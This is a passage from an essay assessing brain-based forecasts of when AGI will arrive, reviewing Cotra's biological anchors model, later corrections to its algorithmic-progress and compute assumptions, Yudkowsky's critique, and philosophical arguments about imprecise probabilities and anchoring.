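The two measured totals are nearly the same, but the assumed rates differ much more. Crox's 2.5 comes from Davidson's default settings, which assume that each year the world economy grows 3%, the share of it spent on computing grows 19%, the share of computing used for training AI grows 55%, and software improves by about 24%. Together these multiply to about 2.4, and slow improvement in chips accounts for the rest. The settings also limit how much of the world's computing can go to AI training. Once the model reaches that limit, in about 2029, physical training compute grows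 only about 25% a year.

Alexander gives 3.6-fold a year both as the total growth Cotra and Davidson assumed and as the measured growth in physical compute alone, which could be a coincidence or a slip. Cotra's long-run assumptions multiply to only about 2.4-fold, and her median date also fits the lower number. Alexander puts twelve orders of magnitude between 2020's largest training run and AGI. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap by 2042, ten years before Cotra's median, while 2.5-fold growth would close it by 2050. So the models probably assumed growth closer to 2.5-fold on average, and the growth error was larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

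Underestimating progress in algorithms was the largest single error with either set of numbers, but the size of its share differs. With Alexander's numbers, it explains about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude per year. With Crox's, it explains a little over half, and physical compute explains the rest.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra had very little evidence for her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who looked at six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much computation each one needed to match AlexNet, the best such system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

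She also knew that software for a family of standard optimisation problems had halved its running time about every 13 months over two decades, and that an older survey of six fields implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a halving time of two to three years, which was slower than the AlexNet study's rate. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like AlexNet's, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment.

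Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold improvement each year means that the computing power needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months. The AlexNet study's rate is equivalent to a 1.7-fold improvement a year, and Cotra's to about 1.3-fold. By this reckoning, about two-thirds of her error on algorithmic progress came from the evidence she used and one-third from her adjustment to it. Even the fastest rate she cited, a halving every 13 months, would have been too slow.

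According to Alexander, later research explains why the study misled her. Measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, unlike improving the best AI systems.

The threefold figure is uncertain too. The effects of better algorithms are hard to separate from those of larger models and better data, and critics think Epoch AI's method overstates the gains from algorithms. Crox allowed for this with a pessimistic scenario in which algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year. If the critics are right, Cotra's estimate was less wrong than it now appears, and something else must explain how quickly AI has improved.

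### The requirement came down as well

Alexander says that rerunning Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers gives AGI in 2030, and concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". But faster growth was only one of the two changes Crox made to the model.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
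| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over scenarios that differ in growth and difficulty | About 2030 |

Davidson's default training requirement was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox replaced it with 2 × 10³² by starting from the AI systems of late 2024. These had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and Crox guessed that they could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model already included an estimate of how much more compute it takes to get from a small percentage to 100%, and Crox used it to calculate the new requirement.

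This lowered the requirement by a factor of 5,000. Cotra's formula would give the same reduction only if the brain figure were about a hundred times lower, 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵. Correcting the requirement alone moved the date by eight years, compared with five or six for correcting growth alone. The brain-based part of the forecast therefore fared worse in the post-mortem than Alexander suggests.

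The requirement could have been too high even if the brain figure wasn't, because it also depends on the effective horizon length and on how efficiently a model learns. Crox's replacement is itself a guess. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence, and starting from 1% or 10% would give a different requirement.

### What a handful of forecasts can show

The AI Futures Project judges that forecasting from the brain has "a surprisingly good track record", mainly because it thinks the predictions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg compare well with what their contemporaries would probably have said. That seems fair for Kurzweil if AGI arrives in the next few years, but Legg's success came from a method other than forecasting from the brain.

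The judgement also relies on a guess about what other people would have predicted, and it leaves out Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s, which count against the method unless one excuses them because nobody paid for the hardware. Cotra's forecast can be compared with actual predictions. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, only five years before her 2052, so her biologically based model did about as well as a survey. But the same survey gave 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which makes it a weak standard for judging her model.

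These forecasts aren't independent. Legg took his view of exponential growth from Kurzweil, and Davidson built on Cotra. All the forecasters assumed that computing power would keep getting cheaper, which it did, so their success on this point counts as only one correct prediction. The success of the hardware forecasts is evidence that price trends continue, but it doesn't test the brain estimates. Moravec's 2004 success would have looked just as good if matching the brain took a million times more computing power than he thought.

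Forecasters who choose many inputs for a model can also unintentionally steer it towards a date that already seems sensible. This could have happened when Cotra chose a slower rate than the one in the main study she used, which moved her forecast closer to conventional opinion. But she had only one study of its kind to choose from, and most of the error was in that study.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as AGI. In 2023 Legg defined it as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. He proposed that a machine would meet this definition once people trying hard could no longer find such a task that it failed. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a later interview in which he attached the 2028 date to "minimal AGI", which matches his 2023 definition. "Full AGI", which could also produce new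 scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later.

That gap is as large as the effect of a serious error in the brain estimate. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a brain estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 shifts a forecast like Cotra's by about three and a half years. So even if everyone agreed that AGI of some sort had arrived in 2030, we couldn't tell from the date whether 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s had been the better estimate. There is no such agreement yet. In June 2026, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, still described human-level AGI as a "next-decade target" for the largest AI organisations.

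### People who gave no date

It is hard to find anyone who considered the brain's computing power carefully, declined to name a figure, and left a record to compare with these forecasts, because people who suspend judgement seldom publish the fact. The AI Futures Project observes that most AI experts don't seem to have thought much about when AGI will arrive, but in Friedman's terms that is closer to having no view than to suspending judgement.

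John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough for AI. He believed it was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's account doesn't mention McCarthy giving a date for AI, and he avoided the embarrassment of predicting it for the 1980s. But he hadn't suspended judgement about computing power, since he believed that about a million operations per second was enough. Nobody has disproved that, because much more efficient software may exist. But his view was a much worse guide to where progress would come from than Moravec's view that AI needed far bigger machines.

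Some of Cotra's critics came closer to abstaining. Alexander describes people who said that probabilities about AI were meaningless and only covered up ignorance. In his view, most of those who argued in bad faith then went on as though AI were a long way off. (Eliezer Yudkowsky also rejected the method, but he argued for an earlier date than Cotra's, so he wasn't abstaining.)

We can compare the options with a standard scoring rule, which squares the difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Cotra gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030. If it is, she scores a poor 0.85, while someone who refused to give a number but planned as if there were no chance scores 1, and someone who said 50% scores 0.25. But someone who always says 50% would also have given even odds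 for 1990 and 2010.

Someone who truly abstained can't be scored. They avoided being wrong in public about 2010 or 2052, which may have helped their reputation, but they also gave others nothing to correct. Crox and Alexander could find the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress because she had written down a rate, her source for it and her doubts about it.

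## How strong is the case for suspending judgement?

The track record can't show whether it was wise to give no figure, because people who gave none left no forecast to score, so the case for suspending judgement has to rest on arguments. Critics of brain-based forecasts argue that the brain's computing power has too little to do with when people will build AGI. Some philosophers argue that thin evidence doesn't justify a precise probability. Another worry is that people who have seen a number rely on it even when they know it is poorly supported.

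### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has been writing about AI timelines since the 1990s, made the best-known attack on forecasting from the brain. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, and with a fictional champion of humility called Humbali. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge.
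2. We can graph the available computing power. We can't graph the growth of knowledge, and we know almost nothing about how much hardware each level of knowledge requires.
3. Ignorance about any one of these is enough to ruin a forecast of the date.
4. A brain figure describes how much computation evolution's design uses. Engineers will build AGI very differently, so the figure tells us almost nothing about how much their design will need.
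5. A brain figure therefore shouldn't supply a date, or even the middle of a wide distribution of dates.

He illustrates the third premise with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, we would know only that the danger was growing, and we couldn't predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

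The third premise is too strong, because it matters how ignorant we are. A 10,000-fold disagreement about the computing power needed to match the brain moves a forecast by four to nineteen years, which leaves the forecast vague but not worthless. The imaginary Moravec similarly argues that an error of three orders of magnitude amounts to only ten years of progress in chips. Yudkowsky answers that a range that wide might contain the right date by luck, and that facts about the retina would still be the wrong facts to base a forecast on.

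Much depends on how far the computing power needed for AGI could be from any estimate for the brain. To gauge what is possible, Yudkowsky imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Such a machine performed roughly 10⁸ operations per second, seven orders of magnitude below Carlsmith's central figure. If that is possible, hardware stopped being the obstacle decades ago, which is close to what John McCarthy believed in the 1970s. But nobody has that textbook, and a forecast of the first AGI concerns what developers will actually know, which considerably narrows the range of plausible requirements.

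Yudkowsky's best evidence for the second premise comes from the history of machine learning. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, which reduces it about 50-fold over the 15 years before 2021. This implies that a researcher in 2006 with 50 times the computing power used in 2021 could have matched the AI of 2021, which Yudkowsky finds absurd. In 2006 researchers could barely train a neural network more than a few layers deep and had no standard way to turn extra computation into better results. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models because nobody knew how to get as much out of one large model.

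Epoch AI's faster rate for algorithms, about threefold a year, would raise the multiple from 50 to 14 million. That figure is more believable, but no multiple is large enough if a method can't use extra computation. New knowledge can evidently change the requirement abruptly, and assuming a smooth rate of progress obscures this.

The objection has less force against a forecast made in 2020 than against Moravec's. By 2020, researchers had a method that kept improving as they added computation. Yudkowsky expected a new approach to overtake it, but Alexander finds in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective that no such shift had happened by early 2026. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees, arguing that developers found a new way to use computation by letting a model work for longer before it answers. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to this change, since GPT-5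 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. A commenter on the post replies that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so they can't replace growth in training. The new technique built on the existing method, so it seems a much smaller break than the one between 2006 and 2021.

### Twenty watts

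Yudkowsky defends the fourth premise, which is the important one, by comparing computation to energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI should also use 20 watts, or that it will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. He thinks it is the same mistake to draw such conclusions from the brain's operations per second. The mistake is obvious for energy because we know how differently brains and chips use it. He argues that it would be obvious for computation too if we knew as much about how brains and future AI systems use computation.

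The comparison does show that two systems with the same abilities needn't consume the same amount of a resource. But watts are a weaker guide to ability than FLOP/s. Two 20-watt computers built 30 years apart differ enormously in how much they can compute, while two machines that perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can run much the same programs at much the same speed, if they have enough memory. Inferring ability from watts requires knowing how efficient both the hardware and the software are, whereas inferring it from FLOP/s requires knowing only how efficient the software is. Software efficiency is still a very large unknown, and Yudkowsky is right that we can't infer from the brain how efficient our software will be.

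More computation has also made computers cleverer, while more electricity without more computation never has, even though computers have drawn more than 20 watts since the 1940s. A reader points out in the first comment below the essay that the computing power used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour has grown by only a few, so hardware probably explains more of the progress. This is a good reason to measure progress in FLOP, but not to think that human-level AI will need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s or any other figure that neuroscience might suggest.

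Even the brain's 20-watt power consumption can be informative when a principle connects it with computation. Landauer's principle implies that the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second on that power. Cotra attempts a similar connection with a formula that estimates training compute from the FLOP/s of a brain-sized model. The formula's weakest part is the assumption that a trained model of about that size would have human abilities, which the 20-watt comparison undermines most.

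Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy at the time, answered the essay in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He argues that most of the critique targets assumptions that Cotra's report explicitly doesn't make, both about how developers will build transformative AI and about how directly the compute estimates should determine timelines. This is a fair defence of the report's caveats, but it doesn't answer the complaint that an estimate of the brain's computing power shouldn't determine the middle of the distribution, because the median of 2052 still came from the anchors.

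### Can a figure be useless and too high?

The imaginary Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation at least gives a soft upper bound. If training a brain-sized network with the estimated computing power would produce AGI, then AGI probably won't need more than that, because better methods can only reduce the requirement. Yudkowsky replies that the bound holds only if the known method would work, which he doubted. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of the human brain and trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

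That reply is less convincing now. AI models have far surpassed GPT-4, and as Alexander notes, the regular relationship between computation and performance has mostly held. This evidence is imperfect, because developers also changed how they train the models. Still, the upper bound's weak point, the assumption that a brain-sized network would be enough, looks much safer than it did in 2021. Karnofsky himself uses the estimates partly as bounds.

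Yudkowsky also thinks that the brain-based estimates are too high. He is confident that a skilled enough builder could make a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. One of his reasons is that most neurons can fire at most about 200 times a second, which gives the brain time for only about 100 successive steps in a quick task such as recognising a face. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them in turn, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a long chain of steps, so some tasks should need much less computation on a chip.

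His other reason is that biology is wasteful. He puts the brain's energy use at about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum, which is within the range Laughlin and colleagues found, and he doesn't expect its software to be close to perfect either. This is weaker evidence, and it fits poorly with the 20-watt comparison. If we can infer almost nothing about how much computation a mind needs from its energy use, we can infer little about wasted computation from wasted energy.

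The imaginary Open Philanthropy then makes its best point, that a predictably high estimate is a soft upper bound and so gives some information about the date, while an estimate that gives no information can't be used to argue that AGI will come sooner. Yudkowsky grants that there is "some justice" in this and revises his position. He now claims that the biological estimate would provide very little information on its own terms and, separately, that his own model of AI progress implies the forecast is too late.

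The revision removes the contradiction, but it also means that the first claim doesn't support the second. Cotra's estimate of 2052 now looks too late, and Alexander and the reply to him both credit Yudkowsky with the better prediction. Yudkowsky based it on a view about AI research, that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better long before 2050. Someone who had only suspended judgement about the brain couldn't have said in 2021 that 2050 was too late, so Yudkowsky's success is not much of an argument for suspending judgement.

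Yudkowsky even suggests a better way to use biology, for people who insist on using it. He starts with the computation needed to repeat evolution, which he puts at 10⁴³ operations, and compares it with the computation needed to run a single brain. As knowledge grows, the computation needed to get to AGI should fall from the first amount towards the second. He estimates that the invention of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, had already reduced it by ten orders of magnitude. He describes this as only a "clever argument" for people whose mistakes he can't all correct, and he doesn't trust it to give a date. But we can still use it to judge the direction in which to expect the estimates to be wrong.

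### Dropping the anchor but keeping the probabilities

Yudkowsky's position stops short of full suspension of judgement. He advises someone who can't answer a question to keep looking for a model that makes narrower predictions. If the search fails, he recommends putting a numerical distribution on the uncertainty anyway, and remembering that it describes one's own ignorance rather than anything in the world. He had never tried to work out a median year for AGI, and he thought that naming years was bad for people's thinking, but he conceded that his behaviour revealed a median well before 2050.

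Yudkowsky objects to centring a wide distribution on a bad estimate and treating the width as humility. Humbali, a character in his dialogue, argues that anyone who might be wrong should spread their forecast out more, which would move the median later. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. That forecast is extremely spread out, but it implies only about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident opinion.

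A broad distribution for the computing power needed to match the brain can still hide a confident opinion. For example, a bell curve over exponents with a median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude gives about a 0.1% chance that the requirement is above 10²¹. Anyone who adopts it has almost ruled out the possibility that a machine has to model the chemistry inside cells. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to about 7%, so anyone who uses such a distribution has to justify its width as well as its median.

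Combining many rough guesses does not necessarily help either. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* works through an estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States, which came out ten times too low. If each of five inputs is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one input is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the product will be wrong by about that much too, even if the other four are accurate. In a brain estimate, the assumption about biological detail could easily be that far off.

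The same post objects to Alexander's point that Cotra's extreme anchors cancel out. Its example is an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth, with a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends the economy and a 10% chance that aliens arrive with new technology. Those extremes also cancel out, but any sensible prime minister would stop trusting the economist. The comparison is unfair to Cotra because the evolution anchor was a deliberately high estimate of the computation a blind search would need, and her middle anchor doesn't rely on it. The size of the human brain could still be relevant even if the nematodes behind the evolution anchor are not.

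Yudkowsky recommends a general planning policy that needs no more than two years' warning of AGI, or less for people who aren't watching closely. He notes that two years before powered flight and nuclear weapons were achieved, some people still said they were 50 years away. This policy doesn't require a brain estimate, but its two-year figure is based on how earlier inventions surprised people, which is a small and selected sample.

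### When the evidence is too thin for a number

Yudkowsky thinks the brain is the wrong thing to measure. The philosophical case for imprecision would apply even if it were the right thing.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, sets out this case fairly before attacking it. In the example, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no relevant statistics or helpful symmetries for estimating how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, so it seems strange to insist on 54%, or on any other figure. By contrast, the probability that an even number of people were born in 1984 is clearly 50%, even though there is hardly any evidence about that either.

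The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, thinks imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, even a perfect reasoner with the same evidence and unlimited computing power should decline to give a single number.

Unlike firing rates, the level of detail a brain model needs is like the bag example, because nobody has a record of similar questions to consult. If Joyce is right, even an ideally careful version of Carlsmith, reading the same papers, shouldn't have settled on 50% for the claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. More analysis wouldn't help, though new experiments could.

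This is a good argument against false precision, but it supports giving a range of probabilities rather than none. The three bell curves described earlier put the probability of the claim between 7% and 69%, which still excludes a lot. However, if the evidence can't justify 50%, it is hard to see how it justifies edges of exactly 7% and 69%. Elga mentions the philosopher Scott Sturgeon's proposal that the edges should be vague too, which seems right but is hard to calculate with.

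### Elga's two bets

Elga objects that nobody can explain how a person with imprecise credences should act. His argument uses two bets, and the claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain will serve as the thing to bet on:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Someone offers you bet A and then, straight afterwards, bet B. You know in advance that both are coming, you won't learn anything about brains in between, and you care only about the money. If you take both, you win $15 on one and lose $10 on the other, so you gain $5 whatever the truth is. Refusing both would be foolish, because it gets you nothing.

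Anyone with a single probability *p* avoids this mistake automatically. The expected value of bet A is 15 − 25*p* dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 60%. The expected value of bet B is 25*p* − 10 dollars, which is positive when *p* is above 40%. Every probability makes at least one of the bets attractive. The committee of three disagrees about both:

| Median of the member's bell curve | Credence in the claim | Expected value of bet A | Expected value of bet B |
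|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 69% | −$2.25 | +$7.25 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 50% | +$2.50 | +$2.50 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 7% | +$13.25 | −$8.25 |

A natural rule for imprecise credences makes a bet optional whenever members of the committee disagree about it. This rule lets you refuse bet A because one member dislikes it and bet B because a different member dislikes it, even though every member would have accepted at least one of the two.

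A real bet on whether 10¹⁵ is enough would be hard to settle, because a working machine would prove that it is, but only a theorem would prove that it isn't. Funders still face similar decisions. One project may be worthwhile only if 10¹⁵ is enough and another only if it isn't, and a funder who judges each alone may reject both even when the pair is worth funding.

### Ways out

The simplest fix is to bet according to the middle of the range, here 38%, which means accepting bet A and refusing bet B. Elga thinks this undermines the reason for using a range. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 38%, it is also too thin to justify paying exactly $38 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true.

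Another idea is that acting narrows your credences. If you refuse bet A, your range shrinks to between 60% and 69%, so you then want bet B. Elga objects that you would be changing your mind about the brain without learning anything about it. In his example, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make you more confident of rain.

You could instead keep your beliefs as they are and plan to take bet B if you refuse bet A, or you could count refusing both bets as irrational even though refusing either one is fine. Elga argues against both proposals by imagining Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not she has already refused bet A, so he thinks refusing it can't be rational in one case and irrational in the other. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because people often have good reason to judge a set of choices together. A funder, for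 example, would normally look at a whole year's grants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that allow people to refuse both bets.

The most damaging reply came from Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. They pointed to a rule that does forbid refusing both. You judge each option by the lowest expected value that any committee member gives it, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. You also think ahead:

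1. If you have accepted bet A, adding bet B guarantees you $5, while stopping there could be worth as little as −$2.25. You would take bet B.
2. If you have refused bet A, bet B could be worth as little as −$8.25, while refusing it is worth nothing. You would refuse bet B.
3. Accepting bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so you accept it.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, agreed that this rule escapes his criticism. But the rule requires you to refuse bet A when it is offered alone, even though two of the three committee members like the bet and the third only mildly dislikes it. It can also require people to pay to avoid relevant information, so a funder who followed it might pay not to hear the result of an experiment on dendrites.

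Elga's argument doesn't refute imprecise credence. As the encyclopedia points out, people who can't rank two goods, such as a career and a friendship, run into the same trouble over a series of choices, yet we don't conclude that all goods must be comparable. In practice, imprecision harms people who make decisions one at a time and decline whatever they are unsure about. But someone with no opinion about the brain can still see that the two bets together guarantee $5.

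### Learning and keeping score

Complete suspension has a worse problem than Elga's bets. Suppose someone with no idea whether 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough represents this by a range of credences from 0% to 100%, and then an experiment gives a result that is twice as likely if it is enough than if it isn't. A credence of 10% rises to 18%, 50% rises to 67%, and 90% rises to 95%. But 0% and 100% don't change, and the other credences still fill the range between them. No amount of further evidence of this kind will narrow the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia.

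The statistician Peter Walley thought it fair that people who start from total ignorance cannot learn from evidence, and noted that those who start from nearly total ignorance can. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concluded that the full range from 0% to 100% is never a legitimate state of belief. That conclusion seems right for brain estimates, since we do know something about the brain. The range from 7% to 69% does respond to evidence. A result 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would move it to between 60% and 98%.

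Ranges are also hard to score. Under the squared-error rule used earlier for Cotra's forecast, a forecaster with a single probability expects to score best by reporting it honestly. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) draws on a theorem that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise probabilities. People could still publish and criticise ranges, but nobody could run a tournament that reliably rewarded honest ones. This is a real loss, because much of what we know about past forecasts comes from comparing stated numbers with events.

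### Numbers that stick

The psychological case starts with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. In an experiment described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then guessed what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

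If a number from a wheel can influence people's guesses, a figure from a long report by a careful researcher can presumably influence them more. Yudkowsky thinks that caveats make this worse. Readers who see many alternative calculations and a list of possible errors give the report more authority, he argues, when they should conclude that it has too many possible errors to use. He offers no evidence for this, and some readers could easily react the opposite way. The wheel experiment doesn't settle the matter, because it tested quick guesses by people who knew little about the subject, while forecasters may spend months on an estimate.

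The forecasts show signs of anchoring. Cotra called the published rates of algorithmic progress her "anchoring points", and they account for most of her error on that input. Carlsmith's starting point of one FLOP per spike may have influenced his range in a similar way.

People who discard the brain figure can still be anchored by other numbers. Yudkowsky cites a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put strong AI about 30 years away, and he suspects that Cotra ended up back at that number because her inputs were adjustable. The forecasts in the previous section fit the rule fairly well when they were made: 30 years for Kurzweil, 32 for Cotra and 27 for Legg, who used no brain figure. However, Kurzweil and Legg kept their dates as the years passed, which the rule doesn't predict. If people choose 30 years because it sounds reasonable, suspending judgement about the brain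 would leave that anchor in place. It may even strengthen the anchor, since nobody has to write it down and defend it. Alexander describes a related mistake, the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people reason that because no forecast is certain, everything will probably stay normal.

A report can withhold a number without leaving readers to supply their own. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes being asked in 2015 to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. The commenter persuaded the bosses that no single figure would help anyone make a decision, explained this at the start of the report, and filled the rest with a flowchart of what might happen and how to respond.

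That was probably the right choice for carbon fibre, where a thousandfold difference in sales separates a major industry from a negligible one. It would also suit questions that depend directly on the brain's FLOP/s, such as how many digital minds a data centre could run. It suits a forecast date less well, because the date is much less sensitive to that figure.

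## How strong is the case for a provisional estimate?

Most people who use an estimate of brain compute don't think the evidence for it is good, but they argue that a rough figure, adopted openly and revised when it proves wrong, is more useful to them than none.

### Betting before the science is finished

Carlsmith distinguishes between how to do neuroscience and how to bet on its results now, "assuming we had to bet". The distinction matters because scientific standards could leave open for a very long time the question of how much computing power is needed to match the brain. Carlsmith cites a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods gave no meaningful account of how the chip processes information. If perfect data about a simple chip isn't enough,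 better recordings of neurons may not soon settle how much detail a brain model needs.

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, makes a similar argument about forecasting transformative AI, which had no established field of experts when he wrote. He asks readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and that climate science did not yet exist. He argues that waiting decades for the field to form before cutting emissions would be a very bad idea.

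But much depends on the words "assuming we had to bet". A funder has to bet on when AI will arrive, because spending nothing is also a bet, but it can often avoid betting on the brain's FLOP/s. Karnofsky himself illustrated this in December 2025, in a discussion that Yudkowsky had started under the title *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that predicting any one quantity takes a lot of work, so he looks for the least effort that still allows good decisions. He compared himself to a trader who cares about whether to buy a stock and how to hedge, and works much less on a full probability distribution for its price. When he oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, from 2016 to 2022, he spent time asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained, which requires neither a median date nor a figure for the brain.

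Having to bet doesn't make weak evidence stronger, either. One participant in the discussion defended biological anchors as a bad way to forecast AI, but better than any other that people have tried. Another asked whether the best available argument deserves much weight if it is still "kind of crazy" in absolute terms. If AGI were coming in a particular year, we should expect to find good arguments for that year. Crazy arguments are easy to find for any year, so finding one tells us little. The defender replied that someone with only vague opinions can reasonably change their view a lot after hearing the first argument that has any connection to reality, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

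Both points seem right, but for different people. A brain estimate can reasonably have a large effect on someone who has hardly thought about AI timelines, but it should have little effect on someone with detailed reasons for expecting another date. Karnofsky made a similar point in his 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, where he granted that the biological anchors give people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

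### A number that others can correct

Karnofsky recalls that he and his colleagues first tested their ideas about AI by talking to AI researchers and economists, but this didn't work well because the ideas were too vague for anyone to refute. Open Philanthropy then produced detailed reports, including Carlsmith's and Cotra's, which gave critics specific claims to dispute. Karnofsky cites Cunningham's law, the saying that "the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong answer".

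Cotra's model attracted useful corrections. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly criticized its reliance on falling chip prices, but added, almost as an aside, that readers should be even more wary because the results also depended on a forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander noted in his Astral Codex Ten retrospective that this forecast turned out to be the input that mattered most.

However, the correction came too late for anyone who had relied on the original probabilities. Alexander points out that the model gave AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by what is now the median forecast date. A planner who trusted that number would have treated the present situation as a remote possibility.

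Being explicit about one quantity can also draw attention away from another. Hobbhahn concluded that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates. Suppose Cotra had given a 20% chance to effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, as it actually did. At that rate, it would take about 12 years to cross the twelve orders of magnitude between the training runs of 2020 and AGI, so about half of that 20% would have gone to dates before 2032. By this rough calculation, her probability of AGI before 2032 would have risen from about 11% to about 19%.

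Her spreadsheet did let other people try their own values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, entered the values he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, "why not admit that the intuition comes first", and that people then look for inputs to match? Kokotajlo answered that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, although it was hard to be sure.

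Yudkowsky is right that a spreadsheet that gives 2030 to one careful user and 2050 to another isn't good evidence for either date. It can still show where the two users disagree. Kokotajlo's main disagreement with Cotra was about the training requirement, which he thought she had set far too high. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, he threw out the biological anchors and used his own estimates of the compute that AGI needs. He kept Cotra's comparison between the compute required and the compute available. This supports writing down a provisional training requirement more than basing one on the brain.

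### Bounds instead of a date

The biological anchors model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data. Karnofsky accepts this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He contrasts the model with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature and can therefore be used to make a best guess. He uses the biological anchors only to decide which opinions about AI timelines are reasonable.

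He reasons that once developers can afford one very expensive way of building transformative AI, someone will probably have used it or found a cheaper way. This is the soft-upper-bound argument that Yudkowsky disputed. In Cotra's model, developers in 2060 can afford to train systems ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take huge amounts of computation to attempt even once. By 2100 they can afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed.

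Karnofsky turned this into probabilities by asking how surprised he would be if transformative AI hadn't arrived by a given year. For 2060 he would be "mildly surprised", which he usually takes to mean a 60–65% probability that it will have arrived by then. He lowered his estimate to 50% because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof.

The table compares his probabilities with those he took from other methods. The last column comes from a report that based its probabilities only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much they had invested, and their lack of success until then.

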